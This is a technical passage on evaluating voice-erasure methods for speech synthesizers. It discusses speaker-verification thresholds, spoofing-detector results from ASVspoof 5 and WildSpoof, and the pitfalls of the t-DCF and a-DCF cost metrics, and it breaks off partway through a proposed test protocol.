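To interpret the average similarity of 0.477 that F5-TTS still reached under TruS, we need to know which embedding network produced it, because Lee and colleagues published no scores for real speakers. They cite the original ECAPA-TDNN paper. If they used that network in its standard form, Kim's thresholds are a rough guide. A steered copy with the average score would pass at the threshold that admits 1% of strangers (0.417) but fail at the one that admits 0.1% (0.527). If the scores also had a standard deviation of about 0.09, as Kim's results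 imply, roughly 75% of copies would pass at the first threshold and 29% at the second.

The citation leaves some doubt about which network was used, because ECAPA-TDNN is also the name of a component that researchers attach to WavLM, a large model trained on unlabelled speech. Lee and colleagues say they follow the VoiceBox study in their choice of metrics, and that study used a WavLM-based network. Studies that follow F5-TTS's own evaluation, such as *Accelerating Diffusion-based Text-to-Speech Model Training with Dual Modality Alignment* (2025), also use one. If the network behaved like the one in the VoiceBox study, 0.477 would again be about two-thirds of the way from a stranger's score to the real speaker's.

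The TruS paper is unlikely to have used a network like the one in the StyleTTS2 study, where strangers score 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.477 would be safely below a stranger's score. In the TruS paper's own results, Sample-Guided Unlearning averaged 0.106 on the same synthesizer, and a method that merely switches voices would not score that low on such a network. If 0.106 is close to a stranger's score, TruS removed only about a third of the excess similarity, lowering the score from 0.657 to 0.477.

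Judging by borrowed thresholds, TruS probably leaves many copies that a lenient verifier would accept, and possibly a substantial share that a strict one would. But thresholds often don't carry over from one set of recordings to another, even with the same network. The unaltered F5-TTS scored 0.668 on speakers reading audiobooks and 0.217 on actors expressing emotion. Lee and colleagues could settle this by scoring pairs of real recordings from the same collections to set a threshold, then counting the copies that exceed it.

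### Why the floor is a stranger and not zero

An acceptance rate means little without the stranger baseline, the share of unrelated speakers accepted at the same threshold. If a verifier accepts 10.6% of an erased synthesizer's copies but only 1% of strangers, the synthesizer still gives an impostor a considerable advantage. If the stranger baseline is 10% instead, that advantage is almost gone, and the remaining problem is a lax threshold.

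An erased synthesizer still has to speak in some voice, and some voices resemble the target's by chance. A verifier that tolerates day-to-day changes in a person's voice will accept some of them. Pushing the acceptance rate below this chance level, let alone to zero, would require the synthesizer to deliberately avoid voices like the target's, and the penalty that did this in the StyleTTS2 study damaged the speech. Avoidance could also reveal information about the target's voice, because the output would always be unusually different from it. Substituting a random voice avoids both problems.

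The baseline has to come from the target's own enrolment, because someone with a common voice will have more accidental matches than someone with a rare one, and a rate pooled over many speakers hides this difference. The baseline also depends on which strangers are compared with the target. Two men with the same accent are likely to match more often than a man and a woman, so pairing people at random can make the baseline lower than the rate an impostor of the target's own sex would achieve.

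Synthesized speech in strangers' voices makes a fairer comparison than recordings of real strangers, because sound quality affects the scores. Carbonneau and colleagues compared clean recordings with noisy versions of the same recordings. Since the speaker was the same, the equal error rate should have stayed near 50%. On ECAPA-TDNN it fell to 34% with moderate noise and to 5% when the noise was as loud as the speech, so the network scored the noisy recordings almost as if they came from someone else. An erasure method that adds noise could therefore lower the acceptance rate without changing the voice much. To control for the synthesizer's ordinary sound, an evaluator can have the unaltered model copy unrelated people and submit the results under the target's name. Lertpetchpun and colleagues produced suitable recordings when they substituted strangers' clips, and Kim's built-in voices serve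 a similar purpose. Any extra noise in the altered model's output would still show up as a difference from these recordings and would need a separate check.

Under a strict threshold, copies that score only slightly higher than strangers on average can still pass much more often. After Teacher-Guided Unlearning, VoiceBox's copies had an average similarity score of 0.169, compared with 0.09 for pairs of different people. The quartiles for those pairs, 0.02 and 0.17, imply a standard deviation of about 0.11 if the scores follow a bell curve. A threshold that accepts 1% of such pairs would then be near 0.35. If the erased copies' scores followed a bell curve with the same spread, about 5% would pass. That would be five times the rate for strangers, though far below the rate for the unaltered model, nearly all of whose copies would probably pass. This estimate depends on the two assumed bell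 curves and a sample of 100 pairs, so a direct count of accepted copies would be more reliable.

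## What a spoofing detector's rejection does and does not show

The acceptance rates so far come from verifiers tested alone. If a service screens calls with a spoofing detector first, fewer copies reach the verifier, and the overall acceptance rate can fall for reasons unrelated to erasure.

### What detectors respond to

Most synthesizers work in stages, any of which can leave traces. The early stages turn the text and the reference clip into acoustic features, which describe how the speech should sound from moment to moment, including the speaker's voice. The final stage, the vocoder, turns those features into a sound wave. According to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), early researchers assumed that synthetic speech had an over-smoothed spectrum and breaks in phase. *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026) adds jitter and shimmer, the tiny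 irregularities of vibrating vocal folds, which vocoders tend to make too smooth or too erratic.

Current detectors learn which cues to use from thousands of recordings labelled genuine or spoofed. Cuccovillo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Encoding Detection is Not All You Need for Synthetic Speech Detection* that most of these detectors respond mainly to the vocoder. They cite studies in which detectors performed far worse when silences were removed from the recordings, and others in which detectors relied on background noise and on frequencies that contain little speech.

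Cuccovillo and colleagues also passed the genuine recordings of an older test set through several neural codecs and left the spoofed ones unchanged. A neural codec compresses sound and rebuilds it with a neural network, much as a vocoder does. With every codec but one, recent detectors became significantly worse at telling the genuine recordings from the spoofed ones, although the genuine recordings were still of real people speaking.

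The cues also vary between detectors. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) reports that AASIST, a widely used detector, relies mostly on background and non-speech sounds, while another, CA-MHFA, rates words that start or stop abruptly as less likely to be genuine.

None of these cues identifies a speaker. A vocoder can leave a trace in the pause between two words whether the synthesizer is copying the target speaker or a stranger, so a detector should reject an altered synthesizer's speech about equally often whether or not the erasure worked.

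Person-of-interest detectors are an exception. They compare a recording with genuine recordings of the claimed speaker, and some reject it as synthetic if the voices are not similar enough. Cuccovillo and colleagues describe this as a different use of speaker verification. Successful erasure would make such a detector reject more copies, so its results in an erasure test belong with the verifier's.

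### Splitting the acceptance rate in two

When an ordinary detector stands in front of a verifier, the spoof acceptance rate is the product of two factors:

share accepted = (share that passes the detector) × (share of those that the verifier accepts)

This holds even if the two systems' decisions are related, because the second factor counts only recordings that have already passed the detector.

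In an invented example, a service accepts 18% of a synthesizer's copies of one customer. Two erasure methods are then tried on that synthesizer.

| Synthesizer | Passes the detector | Verifier accepts those that pass | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Method B | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Methods A and B cut the acceptance rate in the last column by 94% and 90%, but only method A removed the voice. Method B made the speech sound more artificial, so the detector rejects most copies, but the few that still pass match the customer's voice as well as before.

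The difference matters when the detector changes. If an impostor turned to a service with the same verifier but a detector that let half of each synthesizer's copies through, that service would accept 2.5% of method A's copies and 45% of method B's. With no detector, it would accept about 5% of method A's and 90% of method B's, if the copies that the first detector blocked resemble the customer as closely as those it passed.

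That condition needs checking because the copies that pass may be unusual. Their small number also makes the verifier's acceptance rate uncertain. Of 1,000 copies made with method B, 20 would pass the detector and the verifier would accept 18 of them, which is consistent with a true rate between about 70% and 97%. Scoring all 1,000 copies with the verifier gives a much more reliable estimate of how far the voice survives.

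### When erasure damages the speech

No published erasure study has used a spoofing detector, so no case of method B has been confirmed, although several cases of damage could produce one.

The worst is the VoiceBox method that Kim and colleagues tried for comparison, which garbled nearly half the words. It trains the model to move its predictions as far as possible from the original model's whenever it receives a target speaker's clip. It doesn't specify what the model should predict instead, and training became unstable. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model learned to produce noise instead of a different voice. A related method, which reverses the usual training signal for the target speakers' recordings, damaged everyone's speech. Similarity fell to 0.402 for target speakers and 0.437 for retained ones, and the word error rate more than doubled for both.

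A milder case occurred when Lertpetchpun and colleagues erased 15 speakers who were not in StyleTTS2's training data.

| Method | Target similarity | Word error rate on target clips | Predicted quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.90 | 2.66% | 4.32 |
| Stranger's clip substituted | 0.68 | 2.75% | 4.29 |
| Encoder-guided | 0.74 | 2.83% | 4.29 |
| Encoder-guided with penalty | 0.65 | 18.17% | 3.29 |

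The penalty lowered similarity to 0.65, slightly below a stranger's score, but nearly one word in five came out wrong. Using a stranger's clip gave almost the same similarity without adding word errors.

These cases are harder to interpret than method B because badly damaged speech can also fail the verifier, so a low second factor is good evidence of erasure only if the speech is still intact. A word error rate shows whether the words are still recognizable, and would have revealed both the noise and the effect of the penalty.

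Word error rate does not always reflect smaller losses in speech quality. Teacher-Guided Unlearning, the most successful method on VoiceBox, left the word error rate on target speakers' clips almost unchanged. But when listeners compared the quality of that speech with the unaltered model's, they rated it 0.45 points lower on average. For retained speakers, the difference was only 0.02 points. A spoofing detector might also respond to whatever lowered the ratings for target speakers.

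### ASVspoof 5

ASVspoof 5 is the largest public test of how well detectors handle unfamiliar synthesizers. It is the latest in a series of challenges in which research teams compete to detect spoofed speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) cover it in two papers that share the main title *ASVspoof 5*. One describes the database, and the other reports the results of 53 teams.

Earlier editions mostly used about 100 speakers recorded in a single sound-treated room. The new database uses recordings from about 2,000 volunteers who read audiobooks at home or in an office with their own equipment. Specialists in speech synthesis contributed 32 attack algorithms. Eight generated the spoofed speech for the training set, another eight for the development set, on which teams tuned their systems, and the remaining 16 for the evaluation set. The three sets also have no speakers in common, so the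 evaluation tests detectors on algorithms and speakers that were absent from the training and development sets. The evaluation set for stand-alone detection has about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 spoofed ones, many of them compressed in one of 11 ways.

Some contributors also tuned their attacks against stand-in detectors and verifiers that the organisers provided. They could submit trial recordings, see the error rates and adjust. Seven of the 16 evaluation attacks are adversarial, meaning that a filter alters finished synthetic speech to mislead a detector, a verifier or both.

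The organisers also tried to remove accidental cues. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) separates traces inherent in synthesis from those left by one particular program, such as a peak level that is always the same. A detector that relies on the second kind does well in the laboratory but fails when someone changes a setting. In the database paper, Wang and colleagues found that two of the three attacks they examined closely had a fixed peak level. Other attacks differed from genuine speech in the length of the silences at either end. The organisers evened out these features in the development and evaluation sets.

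### Where the verifier and the detector disagree

The database paper gives separate results for a verifier (ECAPA-TDNN), two baseline detectors (RawNet2 and AASIST) and a program that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech. The figures below are equal error rates for separating each attack from genuine speech, so a system at 50% does no better than chance. Above 50%, it tends to score spoofed speech as more genuine than real speech.

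| Attack | Verifier | RawNet2 | AASIST | Quality predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A13, voice conversion | 1.5% | 40.2% | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| A29, recent zero-shot synthesizer (XTTS) | 31.9% | 17.5% | 8.9% | 49.6% |
| A19, joined fragments of real recordings (MaryTTS) | 49.8% | 63.8% | 60.0% | 13.1% |
| A17, zero-shot synthesizer (ZMM-TTS) | 44.6% | 22.6% | 16.4% | 43.1% |
| A18, the same with a filter against detectors | 34.3% | 57.6% | 50.0% | 9.2% |

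A13 was a poor imitator. The verifier distinguished its output from the target speakers about as easily as it distinguished strangers from them, and the embeddings of its output bunched together whoever it was meant to be copying. An erased synthesizer that always answered in one substitute voice might look much the same. RawNet2 nevertheless had great difficulty telling A13's speech from genuine speech. With A29 the position was reversed, as AASIST caught most of the copies and the verifier was often fooled. (A13 comes from the development set, which has no compressed recordings, so its figures are not strictly comparable with the others.)

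The last column also shows the limits of a quality check. The quality predictor could not tell A29 from genuine speech, yet AASIST usually could. Both detectors missed A19, perhaps because it pastes together pieces of real recordings and uses no vocoder, but the quality predictor easily picked it out. Method B therefore remains possible when the quality score after erasure is normal, and a detector may still accept speech with a poor score.

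In A18, a filter made speech harder for spoofing detectors to catch but a worse match to the target speakers. The filter was designed against AASIST and reduced that detector's accuracy to chance. It also caused errors in RawNet2, which it was not designed against. With the filtered speech, however, the speaker verifier's error rate fell from 44.6% to 34.3%.

### How well the best detectors did

The stand-alone detection track had two conditions. In the closed condition, teams could train only on the data provided. In the open condition, they could also use other data and foundation models, which are large networks already trained on huge collections of speech. The main measure was a detection cost that combines both kinds of error. A lower cost is better, and a detector that accepts everything scores 1.

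Foundation models made a large difference. The two baselines, which don't use them, had equal error rates of 36% and 29% on the full evaluation set. Four of the five best open-condition entries had rates between 3.3% and 4.3% on a sample of that set.

In the closed condition, the hardest attack was A19, which used the oldest technology of the 16, and A29 was among the easiest. In the open condition, A19 was among the easiest and the hardest was A28, a public release of the zero-shot synthesizer YourTTS. Even so, the typical cost for A28 among the better half of entries was 0.33.

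Neural codecs caused some of the largest drops in detection performance. With Encodec, one such codec, the best closed-condition entry had a cost of 0.35 and the runner-up 0.55. In the open condition, the top three entries were below 0.2, but the median for the better half was 0.26, higher than for ordinary compression. Adversarial filters designed to fool detectors also substantially reduced performance in the closed condition. Foundation models greatly narrowed the gap between adversarial attacks and the rest, though adversarial attacks generally remained harder to detect.

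### Setting the detector's threshold

These costs are calculated at the best possible threshold for each system, which an operator can't find without already knowing which recordings are spoofed. In the results paper, Wang and colleagues also scored every entry at a threshold fixed beforehand. At that threshold, some of the best open-condition entries did about as badly as a detector that accepts everything.

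This happened to T45, the entry with the lowest cost at its ideal threshold. The fixed threshold was meant for log-likelihood ratios, which are positive when the evidence favours genuine speech and negative when it favours a spoof. The organisers' settings put it at about −0.64. T45 produced scores between 0 and 1, like probabilities, so every recording, including every spoof, scored above the threshold. Converting each score y to log(y / (1 − y)) largely solved the problem without any change to the detector. Another entry, T27, was submitted with calibrated scores and performed nearly as well at the fixed threshold as at its ideal one.

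If an evaluator put T45 in front of a verifier without this conversion, every copy would pass, as if there were no detector. The opposite error would be harder to spot in an erasure study, because a threshold set too high would reject nearly everything and make every erasure method look excellent.

### Synthesizers the detector has never met

After the challenge, the organisers tested four of the five best open-condition entries on samples from other collections, each with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 spoofed recordings.

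| Source of recordings | Equal error rates of the four entries |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3% to 4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4% to 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 16.3% to 26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021 (two sets) | 10.6% to 25.6% |
| In-the-Wild (celebrities and politicians, from the internet) | 6.9% to 14.7% |

Error rates at least doubled for three of the four entries on every other collection, and the fourth did better only on In-the-Wild. The 2015 attacks are more than a decade old, so new synthesizers can't fully explain the errors. The recordings also differed from those in ASVspoof 5, where the same entries coped well with attacks absent from its training set. Unfamiliar synthesizers and unfamiliar recording conditions both seem to matter, but this test doesn't separate their effects.

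More varied training helped only somewhat. The organisers trained another detector on seven combinations of ASVspoof data and tested each version on 14 test sets. The best version had an equal error rate of 12.65% across the pooled test sets. None of the seven got below 21% on Codecfake, a collection made with neural codecs.

An altered synthesizer is also new to the detector, even if the detector's training data included the original. How much the alteration matters probably depends on which stage it changes. Lertpetchpun and colleagues retrained only the StyleTTS2 module that describes the speaker and did not change the last stage, which produces the sound. If detectors respond mainly to that last stage, as Cuccovillo and colleagues argue, the share of copies that pass the detector may hardly change. The version with the penalty is a likely exception because the penalty damages the speech.

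The effect of retraining a whole model is harder to predict. A28 and A14, a system in the development set, are both based on YourTTS, but A14 was trained on the organisers' restricted data. AASIST's equal error rate was 1.2% for A14 and 32.1% for A28. The two systems also use different speaker encoders, and some of A28's recordings were compressed, so training may explain only part of the gap. Still, the pass rate for one version of a synthesizer is a poor predictor of the rate for another, and erasure could raise the rate as easily as lower it.

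The pass rate can also change while the synthesizer stays the same. Cuccovillo and colleagues expect neural codecs to replace today's compression, and genuine calls would then carry many of the traces that detectors now use to identify spoofing. An operator would have to turn away real customers or relax the detector, which would let more of method B's copies reach the verifier, still in the customer's voice.

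## The detection cost of the combined system

A detection cost combines a service's rejected customers and accepted impostors into one number. It multiplies the rate of each kind of error by the damage one such error does and by the share of calls in which it could happen, then adds the results. Spoofing researchers use such costs to rank their systems. An erasure study can use them too, but some versions give misleading results when the synthesizer is under test.

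### Three errors and their prices

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *t-DCF*, introduced the tandem detection cost function for a spoofing detector and a speaker verifier that work together. The pair can make one kind of mistake with each kind of caller:

- It can reject the account holder. The detector rejects a share d of genuine speech, and the verifier rejects a share m of the account holders who get past the detector. Together they reject d + (1 − d)m.
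- It can accept a stranger. The detector has to pass the call and the verifier has to accept it, which it does for a share f of strangers. Together they accept (1 − d)f.
- It can accept a synthetic copy. If the detector passes a share p of copies and the verifier accepts a share v, together they accept pv, which is the spoof acceptance rate.

The t-DCF is the weighted sum of the three:

t-DCF = C_miss π_tar [d + (1 − d)m] + C_fa π_non (1 − d)f + C_spoof π_spoof pv

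Each C is the cost of one error. Each π is a prior, the share of calls the evaluator expects to come from account holders (π_tar), strangers (π_non) or callers with spoofed speech (π_spoof).

In their 2020 paper, Kinnunen and colleagues set the costs and priors using invented figures for an imaginary bank. Rejecting an account holder costs 1, and accepting a stranger or a spoof costs 10. In one version, spoofs make up 5% of calls and account holders make 99% of the rest, so the priors are 0.9405 for account holders, 0.0095 for strangers and 0.05 for spoofs. Kinnunen and colleagues remarked in 2018 that nobody can establish how often spoofing attacks happen, because counting them would require a way to detect them, which is what the research is meant to provide.

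The formula above is the 2020 version. The 2018 version set one price for account holders whom the verifier rejects and another for those whom the detector rejects:

C_miss(verifier) π_tar (1 − d)m + C_miss(detector) π_tar d

The 2020 version of the formula has a single cost for rejecting a genuine customer, because the inconvenience is the same whether the speaker verifier or the spoofing detector rejects them. This reduces the numbers to choose from six to five: three costs and two priors, which determine the third prior. The 2018 experiments set both rejection costs to 1, so the simpler formula would have given the same results.

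The 2018 paper also allows an evaluator who hasn't run the spoofed recordings through the verifier to assume the worst case, in which the verifier treats a copy exactly like the account holder's real voice, so that v = 1 − m. This is a reasonable precaution for someone developing a detector. An erasure study has to avoid this assumption because it gives v the same value before and after erasure, which rules out the effect under study.

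### The same detector, a different synthesizer

The t-DCF was designed to compare detectors. In the ASVspoof 2019 challenge, every team's detector was tested on the same spoofed recordings and with the same verifier, which the organisers supplied. An erasure test instead keeps the detector and verifier fixed and varies the synthesizer.

The rates d, m and f come from people speaking in their own voices, so altering the synthesizer cannot affect them. Only the last term can move:

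cost before − cost after = C_spoof π_spoof × (share of copies accepted before − share accepted after)

At fixed thresholds, the cost ranks synthesizers exactly as the spoof acceptance rate does. The bank can use the cost to put a monetary value on an erasure, but the cost adds no information about the voice beyond what the acceptance rate gives.

The invented service that tried erasure methods A and B shows how little the total can reveal. It accepted 18% of the unaltered synthesizer's copies, 1% of method A's and 1.8% of method B's. Method A removed the voice, while method B only made the speech easier to detect. Suppose also that the detector rejects 5% of genuine callers, and that the verifier rejects 10% of the remaining account holders and accepts 10% of the remaining strangers. With the imaginary bank's costs and priors, the terms are:

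| Synthesizer | Account holders rejected | Strangers accepted | Copies accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.136 | 0.009 | 0.090 | 0.235 |
| Method A | 0.136 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.150 |
| Method B | 0.136 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.154 |

The totals for A and B differ by less than 3%, and genuine callers account for nearly all of each total. As long as the bank keeps this detector, it has little reason to prefer one method over the other. If it switched to a detector that let through half of each synthesizer's copies but treated genuine callers as the current one does, the totals would be 0.158 for method A and 0.370 for method B.

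In 2018, Kinnunen and colleagues argued against judging detectors in isolation. Their example, which is similar to method A's output, is a spoof that sounds natural but doesn't resemble the account holder. A detector that misses it does little harm, because a good verifier will reject the call anyway.

### Verifiers with a single score

The t-DCF needs two scores for every recording, one from the detector and one from the verifier. Spoofing-aware verifiers often work differently. Many combine the evidence about the speaker and the evidence about artificial speech into one score, sometimes inside a single neural network. Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed an architecture-agnostic detection cost function for any system that produces one final score:

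a-DCF(t) = C_miss π_tar P_miss(t) + C_fa π_non P_fa(t) + C_spoof π_spoof P_spoof(t)

Here t is the threshold, and the three P's are the shares of account holders rejected, strangers accepted and spoofs accepted at that threshold. The evaluator calculates these shares from the final decisions, without needing to know how the system reached them. Shim and colleagues compared eight systems and calculated the a-DCF for all of them. They could calculate a t-DCF for only one, because it was the only system made up of a detector and verifier in sequence.

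The measure also replaced an equal error rate that treated both strangers and spoofs as callers to reject. That error rate depends on how many of each the test contains, and Shim and colleagues strongly discourage its use.

According to *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024), the a-DCF was the primary measure in the speaker verification track, one of ASVspoof 5's two main tracks. The organizers probably chose it because a competition open to every design needs a measure that fits them all. The same paper describes a verifier trained directly on a smoothed version of the a-DCF, so the developer's choice of costs and priors affects what the network learns.

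Counting final decisions also avoids the t-DCF's assumption that the detector's and verifier's errors are independent, which lets it multiply p by v. Kinnunen and colleagues defend this assumption mainly as a practical necessity, since it lets different parties measure the two systems on different data. But it can fail in erasure tests. Suppose an erasure method ruins half of a synthesizer's copies, so that both systems reject them, and leaves the other half untouched, so that both accept them. Each system accepts 50% of the copies. Multiplying these rates gives a joint acceptance rate of 25%, but the combined system actually accepts 50%.

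A single score can't separate method A from method B, so a conventional verifier would still have to score the same recordings.

### Minimum costs and fixed thresholds

Most published t-DCF and a-DCF figures are minimums. The evaluator uses the correct labels to calculate the cost at every possible threshold, then reports the lowest. This is useful for comparing detectors because it measures how well a system can tell the classes apart, regardless of how well its developers set the threshold.

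The cost can be far higher when the detector's threshold is fixed in advance, as happened with some of the best ASVspoof 5 detectors. Kinnunen and colleagues had already measured the difference with entries to ASVspoof 2019. On synthetic and converted speech, an entry called T05 had a normalised t-DCF of 0.0367 when they chose its detector threshold using the evaluation recordings, and 0.3260, almost nine times as high, when they used the development recordings. For the best entry on replayed recordings, the cost rose only from 0.0715 to 0.0718. They suggest that the replay attacks were more alike because one simulation had produced them all.

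Minimum costs create a further problem in an erasure study, because the best threshold changes when the synthesizer does. The earlier invented example of ten account holders and ten strangers shows this. Suppose a verifier works without a detector and accepts the following shares of copies. The costs use the imaginary bank's numbers.

| Threshold | Unaltered copies accepted | Cost | Copies accepted after erasure | Cost |
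|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 0.469 | 20% | **0.119** |
| 0.50 | 60% | 0.404 | 10% | 0.154 |
| 0.60 | 10% | **0.332** | 0% | 0.282 |

For a bank operating at a threshold of 0.50, erasure substantially reduces the share of accepted copies, from 60% to 10%. The minimum costs, in bold, occur at a threshold of 0.60 before erasure and 0.40 after it. Between those two points, the cost falls from 0.332 to 0.119 even though the share of accepted copies rises from 10% to 20%. The cost falls only because the lower threshold stops rejecting 30% of account holders.

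### When the divisor changes with the voice

Raw costs are hard to interpret, so researchers usually divide them by the cost of a system that makes the same decision on every call. For the a-DCF and the general t-DCF, the divisor is the cheaper of rejecting everyone and accepting everyone:

min(C_miss π_tar, C_fa π_non + C_spoof π_spoof)

With the bank's numbers this is 0.595. It depends only on the assumed costs and priors, so the synthesizer does not affect it.

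ASVspoof 2019 used a different form, which holds the verifier fixed and varies only the detector. Kinnunen and colleagues write it as:

t-DCF = C₀ + C₁d + C₂p

C₀ = C_miss π_tar m + C_fa π_non f

C₁ = C_miss π_tar − C₀

C₂ = C_spoof π_spoof v

This gives the same raw cost as before. C₀ is what the verifier's own errors would cost if the detector were perfect. The problem is the divisor, which is now C₀ + min(C₁, C₂). This is the cost of the better of two useless detectors, one that passes everything and one that blocks everything. C₂ depends on v, the share of copies that the verifier accepts, and voice erasure is meant to lower v.

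For the invented service, if the verifier accepts the same share of all copies as of those that pass the detector, the results are:

| Synthesizer | Raw cost | Divided by 0.595 | Divisor with the verifier fixed | Cost after that division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.235 | 0.40 | 0.554 | 0.43 |
| Method A | 0.150 | 0.25 | 0.129 | 1.17 |
| Method B | 0.154 | 0.26 | 0.554 | 0.28 |

In the last column, method A, the only method that removed the voice, looks almost three times as bad as doing nothing. This figure is accurate for the detector. A cost above 1 means that the bank would do better without a detector, which is true after method A because the verifier stops nearly all the copies by itself and the detector mostly turns away customers. But the figure is misleading for the synthesizer because it makes successful voice removal look like failure. Reporting the minimum would cap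 method A's figure at 1 but would not fix this, because the divisor would still shrink as the voice disappeared.

An erasure study should therefore report either the raw detection cost or a cost normalised by a divisor calculated only from error costs and priors.

### Rare attacks hide large differences

If spoofs are rare, even a large change in how many succeed barely affects the total detection cost. Kinnunen and colleagues' 2018 results for ASVspoof 2017, a competition on detecting replayed recordings, show this. The table compares two of the competition's ten best detectors with using no detector.

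| Detector | Equal error rate | Cost if 0.1% of calls are spoofs | Cost if 5% of calls are spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0307 | 0.4169 |
| S01 | 6.92% | 0.0277 | 0.1126 |
| S10 | 21.17% | 0.0300 | 0.2554 |

S10 makes three times as many errors as S01 at its equal-error threshold. Its detection cost is only 8% higher than S01's when one call in a thousand is a spoof, but more than double when one in twenty is.

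The same happens with methods A and B. If the spoof prior is 0.001 and 99% of the remaining calls still come from account holders, the invented service's total cost is 0.1547 for the unaltered synthesizer, 0.1530 for method A and 0.1531 for method B. A 94% cut in successful attacks lowers the total cost by about 1%.

The choice of spoof prior can reverse the ranking of two systems. Shim and colleagues tested a single-network verifier with an equal error rate of 0.58% on spoofs and 1.82% on strangers, and another with 1.23% on spoofs and 1.27% on strangers. The first had the lower a-DCF with a spoof prior of 0.05 (0.0222 against 0.0268), but the second had the lower a-DCF with a prior of 0.01 (0.0417 against 0.0578).

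A low spoofing prior may be right for a bank deciding how much to spend on security across all its accounts, but it is the wrong weight for the person who asked for the erasure, who wants to know what will happen if somebody does try to impersonate them. The spoof acceptance rate measures how often such attempts succeed and does not depend on a prior.

### WildSpoof: synthesizers scored by verifiers

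An erasure test needs several synthesizers tested against the same spoofing-aware verifiers, and the WildSpoof Challenge came close to this. *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks and bars teams from entering both. Teams in one track built synthesizers from speech recorded in everyday conditions and submitted about 17,000 recordings imitating 40 speakers. Teams in the other built spoofing-aware verifiers, which the organisers judged by the a-DCF with the same costs and priors as the imaginary bank.

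The organisers then combined the two tracks. Wang, one of the organisers, reports in *Unification of speech deepfake detection and speaker privacy protection* that the verifiers were tested on speech from the synthesis teams and from existing collections such as ASVspoof 5. The organisers did not rank the synthesizers, but Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) published figures for all seven submitted systems, including their own, T05, in *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect*. This section labels the verifiers V01, V02 and V08 because the team numbers in the two tracks overlap.

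| Synthesizer | Speaker similarity | Word error rate | a-DCF, V01 | a-DCF, V02 | a-DCF, V08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T01 | 0.256 | 6.5% | 0.045 | 0.178 | 0.113 |
| T02 | 0.351 | 5.5% | 0.047 | 0.123 | 0.113 |
| T03 | 0.478 | 33.8% | 0.045 | 0.029 | 0.113 |
| T04 | 0.232 | 99.3% | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.110 |
| T05 | 0.280 | 8.7% | 0.158 | 0.523 | 0.256 |
| T06 | 0.478 | 9.5% | 0.153 | 0.379 | 0.229 |
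| T07 | 0.290 | 20.5% | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.113 |

A high cost means that the synthesizer makes the verifier perform worse, so Sun and colleagues present T05's figures as a success. In an erasure study, a low cost would be the better result.

Speaker similarity, which the erasure studies report, is a poor guide to these costs. T03 and T06 have the same similarity, yet T06's cost on V02 is 13 times as high. T05 has the highest cost on all three verifiers with a similarity of only 0.28. The similarity scores need some caution because Sun and colleagues measured 0.51 for their own system on development data and do not explain the drop. Even so, the scores would not have predicted the costs.

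T04 has the lowest or joint lowest detection cost on every verifier, even though a transcription program got nearly every word of its speech wrong. If an erasure method had produced T04, the a-DCF would have made it look like the best of the seven.

V08 gave four synthesizers the same cost, 0.1125 before rounding, although their word error rates ranged from 5.5% to 33.8%. Errors on genuine callers probably make up most of that figure, because even T04's garbled speech produced a cost of 0.1098. Those errors are the fixed part of the cost, and they make the test insensitive to further improvement in the synthesizer.

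The costs are presumably minimums, since Wu and colleagues asked the verifier teams for scores on any scale, without a threshold. Each cost may therefore come from a different threshold, and none converts exactly into an acceptance rate, but each sets an upper limit on that rate. If the costs are normalised in the usual way, the spoof term is at most 0.595 times the published cost. Dividing this maximum by C_spoof π_spoof, which is 0.5, gives the largest possible share of accepted copies. For V02 at its chosen threshold, that is 62% for T05 and 3% for T04.

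A verifier that does well on one collection may do badly on another. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (2026) describes a WildSpoof entry trained on SpoofCeleb, a collection of speech recorded in everyday conditions and synthetic speech based on it. The entry's a-DCF was 0.0375 on SpoofCeleb's evaluation recordings, but 0.40 on ASVspoof 5 and 0.32 on another older collection. Its average over the challenge's four test collections was 0.2017. If that is a plain average, the a-DCF on the remaining two, SpoofCeleb and the speech from the new synthesizers, averaged about 0.04.

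This verifier performed well on synthesizers absent from its training data but poorly on older collections. One likely reason is that the new synthesizers were trained on the same kind of recordings as the verifier. According to the WildSpoof Challenge's *Challenge Description*, SpoofCeleb's human speech also supplied training data for the synthesis track. An erasure study that tested its synthesizer only on a verifier like this one, with recordings from a familiar source, could report a low detection cost that would rise with a different microphone.

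## How to design a fair test

The protocol in this section combines methods from several sources, and no published erasure study has run it. The closest published precedent is the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023), the rules by which accredited laboratories certify fingerprint, face, iris and voice recognition for login devices. FIDO laboratories test one recognition system against many kinds of attack, whereas an erasure test keeps the recognition systems fixed and changes the synthesizer.

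The test has six steps:

1. Divide the speakers into three groups with nobody in common. Developers tune the erasure method on one group, evaluators set the thresholds on another, and the test uses the third.
2. Divide each target speaker's recordings into separate sets for the erasure itself, for enrolment, for genuine test calls and for the reference clips that the synthesizer will copy.
3. Fix the verifiers, the spoofing detector, all thresholds, the number of attempts per call and the rules for excluding recordings before generating any test speech.
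4. Produce recordings for the six conditions below, with the same sentences in every synthetic condition.
5. Submit every recording to every verifier, including recordings that the detector would block, and save each score and decision.
6. Calculate acceptance rates for each target speaker separately, then compare them with the stranger baseline.

### Six conditions

| Recording | Claimed identity | Mistake it guards against |
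|---|---|---|
| Genuine speech of the target | Target | The verifier rejects even the real person |
| Genuine speech of strangers | Target | The threshold lets almost anyone in |
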